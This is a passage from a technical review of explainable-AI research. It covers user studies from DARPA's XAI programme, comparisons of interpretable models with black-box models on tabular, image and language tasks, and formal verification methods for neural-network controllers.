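The other was the pair of common test problems for the second phase, one in data analytics and one in autonomy. The managers write that exploring many approaches across many domains soon seemed more valuable. No single problem suits both a model of cooking videos and an agent that plays a strategy game, but several teams were already working on similar problems. In Gunning and Aha's list of first-phase test problems, four teams are answering questions about images (Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN and Rutgers) and three are using or planning to use the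 game StarCraft II (Berkeley, Charles River Analytics and Oregon State). Common tests within those groups look feasible.

Nobody can rank the explanation methods without testing them on the same tasks with comparable participants. If one team's explanations raise users' accuracy from 30% to 50% on a choice among four actions, and another's raise it from 85% to 90% on a yes-or-no question, the difference may come from the explanations, the tasks or the people. Teams that choose their own tasks can also choose ones that suit their methods. The 12,700 participants were spread across many separate experiments, so the large total doesn't make any one result more certain.

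### Oregon State's comparison of four kinds of explanation

The Oregon State study *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, whose saliency maps and reward bars the previous section described, was one of the most informative experiments. It compared what 124 people learned about a game-playing agent from different explanations. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games.

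The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack an object in one of four quarters. Over two hours, participants worked through 14 of its decisions. They predicted each attack and then saw what the agent did. After that, one group saw saliency maps as an explanation, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric that gave a quarter of the marks for each of four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

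People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. The paper reports F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them, but no effect sizes. These can be worked out. The share of the variation in scores that a two-way comparison accounts for is

η² = F / (F + df),

where df is the degrees of freedom within the groups, roughly the number of participants. For both explanations against neither, this gives 8.369 / (8.369 + 59), or about 0.12. *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, follows from the same figures if the groups are about equal in size.

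| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Share of variation (η²) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% | 0.75 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% | 0.46 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% | 0.31 |

By the usual conventions, 0.75 is a medium to large effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, so the evidence for saliency maps is weak. The paper concludes that people needed both explanations for a significant improvement over the control group. This matches the significance tests, but with only about 30 people per group, a useful effect of reward bars alone could easily have fallen short of significance.

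Participants' predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved during the session. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. On another decision, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank. In four easy cases, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

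On three decisions, participants who had both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which control participants could guess from a simple rule. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and abandoned the right answer as a result. The group with both explanations also took longer than the added time for reading the maps and the bars separately would predict, and its members ran out of time 17 times, out of 27 across all groups.

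The explanations helped people describe the agent but did not consistently improve their predictions of what it would do. This is a problem for DARPA's second goal, because an operator delegating a mission needs to know what the vehicle will do. The study offers stronger support for using explanations to find faults. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, so it learned to expect penalties for this and kept expecting them after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this error, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

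Septon and colleagues later found a clearer benefit from reward bars. They asked people to judge which rewards agents weighted most heavily in a driving simulation and the game Pacman, and the bars improved the answers in both. Adding summaries of the agent's behaviour brought no further improvement overall, though it seemed to help in the driving task when two rewards differed only slightly. This test was less demanding than predicting the agent's next action, because the question was close to what the bars show.

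### Giving people a method for using explanations

Oregon State's researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its game. For a contest in StarCraft II, they built a new agent that predicted how the game would develop and searched a tree of possible moves. The interface could show part of that tree as an explanation. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe comparing this agent with one that made no such predictions.

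The comparison involved 22 students, 11 for each agent. Those who saw the search tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 students who saw the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 in the other group. The tree also gave students much more to talk about, so the higher count is weak evidence that they understood more.

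The researchers also noticed that participants had to work out how to examine the explanations while trying to understand the agent. To give them a procedure, the researchers adapted the US Army's *after-action review*, a structured discussion that soldiers hold after an exercise. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewers then discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what they learned. They finish by drawing lessons from all the decisions together.

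*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They had to find faults in the reasoning of an agent that was going to lose. The explanations contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two "immortals", a type of soldier, in the next round, even though the opponent had a single building that could produce only one per round.

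Both groups predicted the agent's moves and saw the same explanations. The 33 people in the review group also answered questions about why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They could label the problems they found, but had to finish one branch of the tree before starting another. The other 32 people could search the tree however they liked.

| Measure | With review procedure | Without | Cohen's d |
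|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 | not given |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 0.233 | 0.080 | 1.12 |
| Precision (share of reports that identified real faults) | 0.179 | 0.116 | 0.51 |

The review group's average recall was about three times the other group's. Its precision was also higher, so the gain did not come from reporting problems indiscriminately. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities.

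Even so, the review group missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of its reports were wrong. The researchers had made the task easier by exaggerating some faults that pilot participants rarely noticed and trimming the tree to a part that contained all ten. But they also limited the time and did not tell participants what counted as a fault, which probably lowered the scores. The review group spent more time on the task, so some of its advantage may have come from extra effort.

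Every group in this experiment had explanations, so the result is good evidence for the review procedure but does not show how much the explanations contributed. Anyone deploying such a system may benefit more from a disciplined way of questioning it than from another kind of chart.

### Berkeley's car that takes advice

According to the managers' retrospective, Berkeley researchers made the "intriguing" finding that people trust a system more if it takes advice than if it only explains itself. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result. Its driving model describes the scene in words, turns the description into a command such as "slow down" and uses the command to control the car. A person can supply a missing observation, such as "there is a stop sign".

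In a simulator, the model failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. It failed less often when the researchers gave it the relevant observation as advice. Kim and colleagues then recruited 20 people online and split them into two groups of ten. One group saw only the car's behaviour. The other also saw a map of the model's attention and a written explanation, and then saw how the car drove before and after it received advice. Everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

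Explanations raised trust slightly, and advice raised it more. The paper calls the increase from advice significant but gives no statistical test or effect size. With ten responses per condition, one person changing their answer moves a result by ten percentage points. Everyone rated the explanations before the advice, so their trust may have grown just because they had seen more of the system.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the advice made the car stop where it had previously failed to, so people may have trusted it more because it drove better. A fairer test would compare the advised car with one that had improved by the same amount without advice. The study also measured how much people trusted the car, whereas DARPA wanted trust to be appropriate. A passenger who has watched the car obey a warning about a stop sign may wrongly conclude that it will notice the next one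 without a warning.

### Confidence without better decisions

Studies of existing explanation methods in more realistic work have produced some discouraging results. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment with fraud analysts and real online transactions from Feedzai, a financial technology company. Some analysts saw only the model's score for a transaction, while others also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, and Tree Interpreter does something similar for models made of decision trees. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions.

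This is close to DARPA's original example, since professionals were deciding whether to act on an algorithm's alerts. Chen and Talwalkar's group also trained machine-learning models to make the same decisions from the information on the analysts' screens, with similarly negative results. The explanations seem to have contained little that would help anyone tell fraud from honest purchases, which suggests that analysts misreading or ignoring them wasn't the only problem.

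Another experiment simulated choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Participants matched documents with the help of a model, and some saw passages highlighted by standard explanation methods. This group made significantly worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's scores, though most of them believed the highlights were helpful.

Even explanations made by people can have this effect. In a question-answering study, researchers collected 156 explanations from 40 people and compared them with machine-made ones in an experiment with 136 participants. The participants found the human saliency maps more helpful than the machine ones. But performance tended to be lower where trust in the model and its explanations was higher, possibly because a helpful explanation can lower performance when it supports a wrong answer from the AI.

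Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences over five years. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's behaviour. Effects on trust were also mixed, with about half the studies finding a benefit. Being able to interact with a model had positive effects, which fits Berkeley's result. The review counts findings without pooling effect sizes, so a small study can count as much as a large one. Still, the gap it found between how well people felt they understood a model and how well they did on tests matches the result of the document-matching experiment.

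### Whether it depends on the task and the user

The main defence of explanations is that they work in some cases, but average results hide this. The managers argue that no solution is universal, because a doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. Dodge and colleagues compare explanation to teaching, where the right lesson depends on the pupil, the subject and what the pupil should be able to do afterwards.

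Oregon State's data support this. Reward bars exposed an error in the agent's values that nobody without them noticed, but the same bars combined with saliency maps got in the way when a simple rule was enough. Averaging over all 14 decisions would partly cancel out these effects. The document-matching experiment also supports this. Chen and Talwalkar's group designed highlights specifically for that task, marking similar passages in the two documents, and people with these highlights did better than people with the standard explanations or no highlights. The new highlights showed people the evidence they needed for their own decision without explaining how the model worked.

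If the benefit of an explanation depends on the task and the user, an agency can't assume that a method from a public toolkit will help its own analysts. It has to run another experiment. Researchers can also use this dependence to excuse any failure after the fact, unless they say in advance which people and tasks should benefit. XAI's common test problems would have been a good place to make such predictions, because researchers could have tested several methods on the same tasks with the same kinds of user.

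## Whether interpretable models now match deep learning

DARPA's call for XAI proposals included a notional chart of performance against explainability, like the one Gunning showed to bidders. On the chart, deep learning had the best performance and the worst explainability, decision trees had the reverse, and graphical models and random forests were in between. The axes had no units, and the points were not based on measurements. When Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019, they wrote that the tension between performance and explainability seemed inherent.

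According to the chart, anyone who wants a readable model must accept more mistakes. If that is wrong, an agency could often do without black boxes, and much of XAI's post-hoc work dealt with an avoidable problem.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) attacked the chart as a product of blind belief. She questioned whether it was fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. She also objected that the chart seemed to assume a fixed data set, when in practice analysts can read a model, notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. Rudin had worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from records that included accounts of cables from the 1890s. Algorithms differed in performance by at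 most 1% on a fixed version of that data, but interpreting the models and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black box it describes.
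3. In high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, misleading explanations and hidden errors can do serious harm.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models wherever these perform as well.

To support the first premise, Rudin cites a model that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy is weak evidence about deep learning. A 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO is better evidence. FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but Rudin reports that interpretable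 models performed as well on the data. Her team's additive model won a prize.

An algorithm called CORELS found the three Florida rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Rudin suspects that such short, accurate models exist for many problems. She reasons that if many different models have nearly equal accuracy on a data set, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She calls this group of models a *Rashomon set*. Her hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular problem.

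The second premise follows from defining an explanation as a simple model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were exact, nobody would need the black box. Even a model that matched every output might not explain the black box, because the two could use different information. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data sets, so an imitation could predict the same arrests from race and wrongly suggest that the original used race too.

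This is a strong objection to imitation models, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers, as Oregon State's reward bars were. A rough explanation can also expose a crude fault. Rudin describes a medical network that responded to the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, and she accepts that even explanations of a black box would have revealed the problem.

On the third premise, she points out that a complicated model leaves more room for clerical error. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A judge who can't read the model also can't tell what it leaves out. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime.

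### What the argument leaves open

Rudin proposes that governments consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would not cover cases where the black box performs better. If, for example, a black box detects 95 tumours in 100 and the best interpretable model detects 90, somebody has to decide whether being able to understand the model's reasoning justifies missing five more tumours. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that sell black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This is easier to defend because it would produce the missing comparisons between the two kinds of model.

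Interpretable models can also be harder to build. Finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that models designed to be sparse took significantly longer to train. Someone with knowledge of the field must also decide what "interpretable" means there, and many organisations have no such analyst. Rudin replies that an analyst's time matters less than avoiding a flawed decision about parole or surgery.

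The most serious difficulty is that the first premise covers only data with meaningful features, such as a column headed "prior arrests". A single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. Her case was weakest for video and images, the kind of data DARPA's analyst was searching.

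### Tables: close to boosted trees, far behind the newest networks

The best-tested interpretable model for tables is the *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM). It is an additive model that can include functions of two inputs as well as one:

score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each single-input function can be plotted as a curve, and each two-input function as a coloured map. The usual black-box alternative is a set of *boosted trees*, hundreds of decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before them. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular versions.

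In *BAM*, Koike (2026) ran several kinds of model on the same six data sets. The figures for the first three data sets are prediction errors, so lower is better. The figures for the others are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

| Data set | Linear model | Single decision tree | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Better of XGBoost and a deep network |
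|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (error) | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bike rentals (error) | 141.9 | 58.6 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.821 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.731 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.749 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.656 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

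With pairs, EBM matched or beat both black boxes on four of the six, which supports Rudin's first premise. Its clearest loss was on bike rentals, where the inputs interact strongly. A sum of single-input functions can't represent a morning peak that occurs only on working days, and adding pairs halved the error. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that an additive model will still struggle when the outcome depends on many inputs at once. The single trees did badly, but they were CART trees with default settings, which Rudin called an unfair comparison.

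The larger benchmark TabArena ranks methods on 51 data sets. Its *Elo* ratings, borrowed from chess, convert head-to-head wins into points. A method rated d points above another should beat it on a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the data sets. A lead of 400 points therefore means winning ten times for every loss, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains. TabArena also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method's error on each data set is lower than a given method's, averaged over the data sets. These are selected results from the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods:

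| Method | Kind | Elo, all 51 | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Improvability, all 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular network | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Tabular network | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
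| Linear | Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

All but the two networks are averages of several tuned models. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scored 1,220.

The ratings imply that XGBoost would beat EBM on about 65% of the data sets. The difference is small for classification (choosing a category) and much larger for regression (predicting a number). The ratings also imply that Kumo-Tabular, one of the new tabular networks, would beat EBM on about 98% of the data sets and XGBoost on about 97%.

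These networks are trained on large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. They then take the user's labelled rows as input and predict the missing labels without further training. Each prediction comes from a neural computation over many rows at once, which is even harder to follow than a set of boosted trees.

The gap on tabular data has widened quickly. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, the top method led EBM by 277 points, and by October 2026 the lead was 703. Over the same period, EBM's deficit to XGBoost fell from 154 points to 105. These figures are only roughly comparable because the list of competitors changed, but they suggest that EBM kept up with boosted trees while a new kind of black-box model overtook both. The rankings were still changing in November, when *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a newer version of LimiX-2 ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

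Elo exaggerates the practical difference because it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN, another tabular network, and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification data sets. A hospital might reasonably accept a score 0.026 lower for a model its doctors could check. On the improvability measure, however, the best method's error was on average about a fifth lower than EBM's, which would be a lot to give up in some uses.

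It is also debatable whether people can really read an EBM. Koike argues that its curves and maps are often too irregular to check against what experts know. His own model, BAM, restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. In a version with three terms, the score for one Titanic passenger is

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92,

so the model predicts death. The large negative term represents adults travelling in the lower class. Anyone can follow this, but the simplicity has a price. With 15 terms, BAM's error was 27% higher than that of EBM with pairs on housing and about a third higher on bike rentals. Neural networks can also make their reasoning on tables more readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that equalled XGBoost on two data sets and fell slightly behind on four.

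### Images: readable parts on top of ordinary networks

Rudin's main example for images is a *prototype network*. During training, it selects parts of training pictures as typical examples of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular species of bird. It then classifies a new picture in three steps:

1. An ordinary neural network turns each region of the picture into a set of numbers.
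2. A prototype layer measures how similar the regions are to each stored example.
3. The network adds up the weighted similarities for each class and chooses the class with the highest total.

A user can see that the network classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of sparrows in the training set. These similarities determine the answer, whereas a saliency map may highlight features that didn't. But the user still can't see why the network rates two throats as similar. The rating might depend on their colour or on the lighting in the photographs.

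A *concept bottleneck* network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "red crown" or "black wing", and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. If the last step is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept estimates. The designer needs concept labels for the training pictures, and the network loses any useful information that the concepts leave out. A later design adds an unnamed channel for the remaining information, which can recover accuracy but also lets part of the decision bypass the named concepts.

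Rudin describes prototype networks as "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes they were built from, but she gives no figures. A later review she co-wrote, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), goes further and says interpretable vision networks keep their accuracy even on the most challenging benchmarks. It cites six papers from 2018 to 2020 for this.

Those claims are too narrow to prove the chart's critics right. Adding a prototype layer to an older network may reduce its accuracy only slightly, but this doesn't show that the result matches the best image model available. EBM also looked competitive on tables until stronger black-box models arrived. The performance gap in late 2026 is therefore less certain for images than for tables, and the readable part of the model is smaller.

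### Language: one very expensive method and one partial method

Interpretable language models were barely an option when XAI ended. Two attempts since then show different ways of paying for interpretability.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Python code. A normal transformer is dense, meaning almost all its weights, the adjustable numbers connecting its units, are nonzero. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, so a person has some chance of following them.

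The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining *circuits* were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and a later part of the model copies that type to the end of the text.

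The team used its understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the team expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did make errors on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had looked for is better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation alone.

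However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a researcher needed about a day to examine each of three circuits by hand. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the ability of leading systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, since it found clear meanings for many single weights, far more than in dense models, but it does not reduce the computing power they need.

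Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, accept a less complete kind of interpretability at a much lower price. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. Julius Adebayo, who led the weight-randomisation study of saliency maps, is its senior author. The team built software that labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. They then placed a concept bottleneck between the main network and the step that chooses the next word. The score for each possible word is a sum:

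score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else.

This is exact, much like the additive models for tables, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. But the main network that determines which concepts are present is still an ordinary transformer, so a user can learn that the concept "contract law" raised a word's score without learning how the model detected that concept.

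Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison does not separate the effect of making the model interpretable from the effect of less training. Guide Labs ran a cleaner test by comparing models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and the models' scores on measures of interpretability improved. Guide Labs chose those measures itself, and the largest model it trained is still small by current standards.

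Other researchers disagree about whether interpretability has to reduce performance. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, say their interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones, and call the trade-off an artefact of design. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, concludes that concept-bottleneck and weight-sparse models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Both can be right, because an interpretable model may equal an opaque model of the same size and still be far behind the best language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats much of the design problem as open.

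### Did explainability improve performance in XAI?

XAI's managers wrote in 2021 that they had found "evidence that explainability can improve performance". They suggested that a network that must also produce explanations receives extra training signals, which could lead it to learn better representations of the world. For example, a bird classifier whose explanations have to mention a red crown may learn to detect red crowns. They added that explainability may not improve performance in every case and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

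Their statement comes with no experiment or accuracy figure, so its strength is hard to judge. The mechanism is plausible, but it would not prove that explanations themselves help. People who explain training pictures add information about them, and the same number of extra labels of another kind might help just as much. A proper test would train one network with explanations, one with an equal amount of other labelling and one with neither.

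Such a gain would also not settle whether interpretable models match deep learning. A network that improves when it learns to give reasons may still be a black box, and those reasons may not reflect how it computes its answers. The common test problems that XAI dropped might have shown whether any interpretable model came close to the best black boxes. MIT's network dissection results are firmer evidence against a fixed trade-off between interpretability and performance.

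### The gap in late 2026 and who paid to narrow it

DARPA's chart wrongly implied that a more readable model is always less accurate. On many tabular datasets, an additive model is about as accurate as boosted trees, and Rudin's recommendation is sensible there unless a small gain in accuracy matters a great deal. But the best black-box models now clearly lead on tabular data too, and nobody has built a fully readable model that competes with the leading language models. The gap is smallest where people have already organised the data into meaningful columns, because deep learning's ability to learn useful features from raw images and text is less of an advantage there.

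Little of the progress on interpretable models can be traced to XAI. The research behind EBM appeared between 2012 and 2015, before the programme started. Rudin lists DARPA among the funders of her critique of the agency's chart, along with the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. However, her paper doesn't name the DARPA programme, and her university led none of the XAI teams. A Japanese public research grant supported BAM. OpenAI and Guide Labs produced the two language models, and companies including Google and Xiaomi are developing the tabular networks that now outperform EBM.

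XAI's most distinctive contribution to inherently interpretable modelling was the Dallas team's work on tractable probabilistic models. None of the 99 methods on TabArena's October leaderboard is a model of that kind, so the leaderboard provides no evidence that the Dallas models narrowed the performance gap. It also isn't a fair test of everything those models were meant to do.

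## Proving properties of neural networks under Assured Autonomy

Researchers on Assured Autonomy accepted that vehicles would contain neural networks nobody could interpret. They mostly left the performance gap unaddressed and tried to prove properties of the networks' behaviour. DARPA placed this work in the programme's first technical area, "Design for Assurance", together with simulation and test generation.

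The basic question is short. Given a network N, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of safe outputs:

for every x in X, is N(x) in Y?

In the runway example, X might be every permitted starting position, and Y every steering angle that keeps the wheels on the tarmac. Verification tools usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If a tool finds one, running the network once on that input will confirm it. If the tool can show that none exists, it has proved the property. A tool is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

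### Two cases for every unit

Most of the networks in this research consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Each case is linear by itself, and computers solve linear problems quickly. But the case that applies to each unit isn't known in advance, and n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

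Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Finding a counterexample can be as hard as 3-SAT, the puzzle of choosing true or false for many variables so that every clause in a list, such as "p or q or not r", holds. Their proof turns any such puzzle into a network. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, each 1 for true or 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute whether the clause holds:

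y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For each clause, the result is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results, and an input solves the puzzle if the total equals the number of clauses. A tool that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that. Real networks aren't designed to encode these puzzles, so a good tool can still be fast on many of them.

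A network with two units shows where the difficulty comes from. Its inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)
output = h₁ − h₂.

The property to prove is that the output is never negative. The method that takes the least computation is to track the range of each quantity. Since a + b lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output must then lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which doesn't rule out a negative value.

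The bound of −1 is correct but too loose. It combines h₁ = 0, which requires a and b to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires a to be 1. Since a can't be both 0 and 1, no input gives this combination, but the ranges leave out the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same a and b.

Splitting into cases recovers this information. The first unit needs no split, because a + b is never negative. For the second:

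- If a is at least b, then h₂ = a − b and the output is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b.
- If a is less than b, then h₂ = 0 and the output is a + b.

Neither 2b nor a + b can be negative, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. Practical tools differ mainly in how they delay splitting until it is necessary.

### Searching for a counterexample

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. The search runs roughly as follows:

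1. Start with trial values and correct any that lie outside their permitted range.
2. Correct any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem into its two cases.
4. Throughout the search, work out tighter limits on the variables, which can settle a unit's case without a split.

Katz and colleagues found that, with the tighter limits, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simple properties of networks with 300 units, the best general-purpose solver finished three within a four-hour time limit. Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

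Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would be much slower. The software measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so a "proof" from such a tool is strong evidence but not a proof in the mathematical sense.

Its successor, Marabou, handles more kinds of network and can divide a problem among several processors. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou as performing on par with the best tools and lists uses beyond the standard tests, such as finding inputs that would trap a robot's navigation system in an endless loop.

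### Pushing whole sets through a network

Another approach follows all the inputs through the network at once. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool from Vanderbilt University that starts with the set X and computes, layer by layer, the set of values the network can reach. If the final set lies inside Y, the network is safe.

The tool's main way of describing a set is the *star set*,

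{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ },

where c is a centre point, the v's are directions and the α's can take any values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Weighted sums are easy to apply to a star set, because only c and the v's change. A ReLU may cut the set in two. In the example above, the tool would cut the square of possible inputs along the line a = b and carry both triangles forward exactly.

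Each piece may split again at the next unit, so the number of pieces can grow very quickly. NNV therefore also has an approximate mode that replaces the pieces with a single larger set. This mode is faster and still sound, but if the set extends outside Y, the network may be unsafe or the approximation may be too loose. NNV then runs simulations to look for a real counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

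### A controller and the machine it controls

A proof about a single output isn't enough to show that a vehicle is safe, because the network's command changes the vehicle's position, which changes the network's next input. An error that looks harmless in one step may build up over 50 steps. The safety of the whole loop depends on both the network and the *plant*, the machine being controlled.

Ivanov and Weimer (2018), in *Verisig*, found a neat way of analysing both together. Their method applies to networks built from sigmoid units, which squash any number smoothly into the range between 0 and 1. A sigmoid σ satisfies the differential equation

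dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ),

so a network of sigmoids can be rewritten as a *hybrid system*, a set of differential equations with switches between them. Engineers already describe many machines in this form and have tools for computing which states such a system can reach. Verisig joins the network's equations to the plant's and passes the combined system to one of those tools.

NNV also analyses closed loops, and its cruise-control test shows how much the result depends on the plant model. A small network, with five layers of 20 units, controlled a car travelling at about 30 metres per second, roughly 60 metres behind another car. When the car in front braked, the following car had to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel for the next five seconds. At its starting speed, the required gap was about 52 metres.

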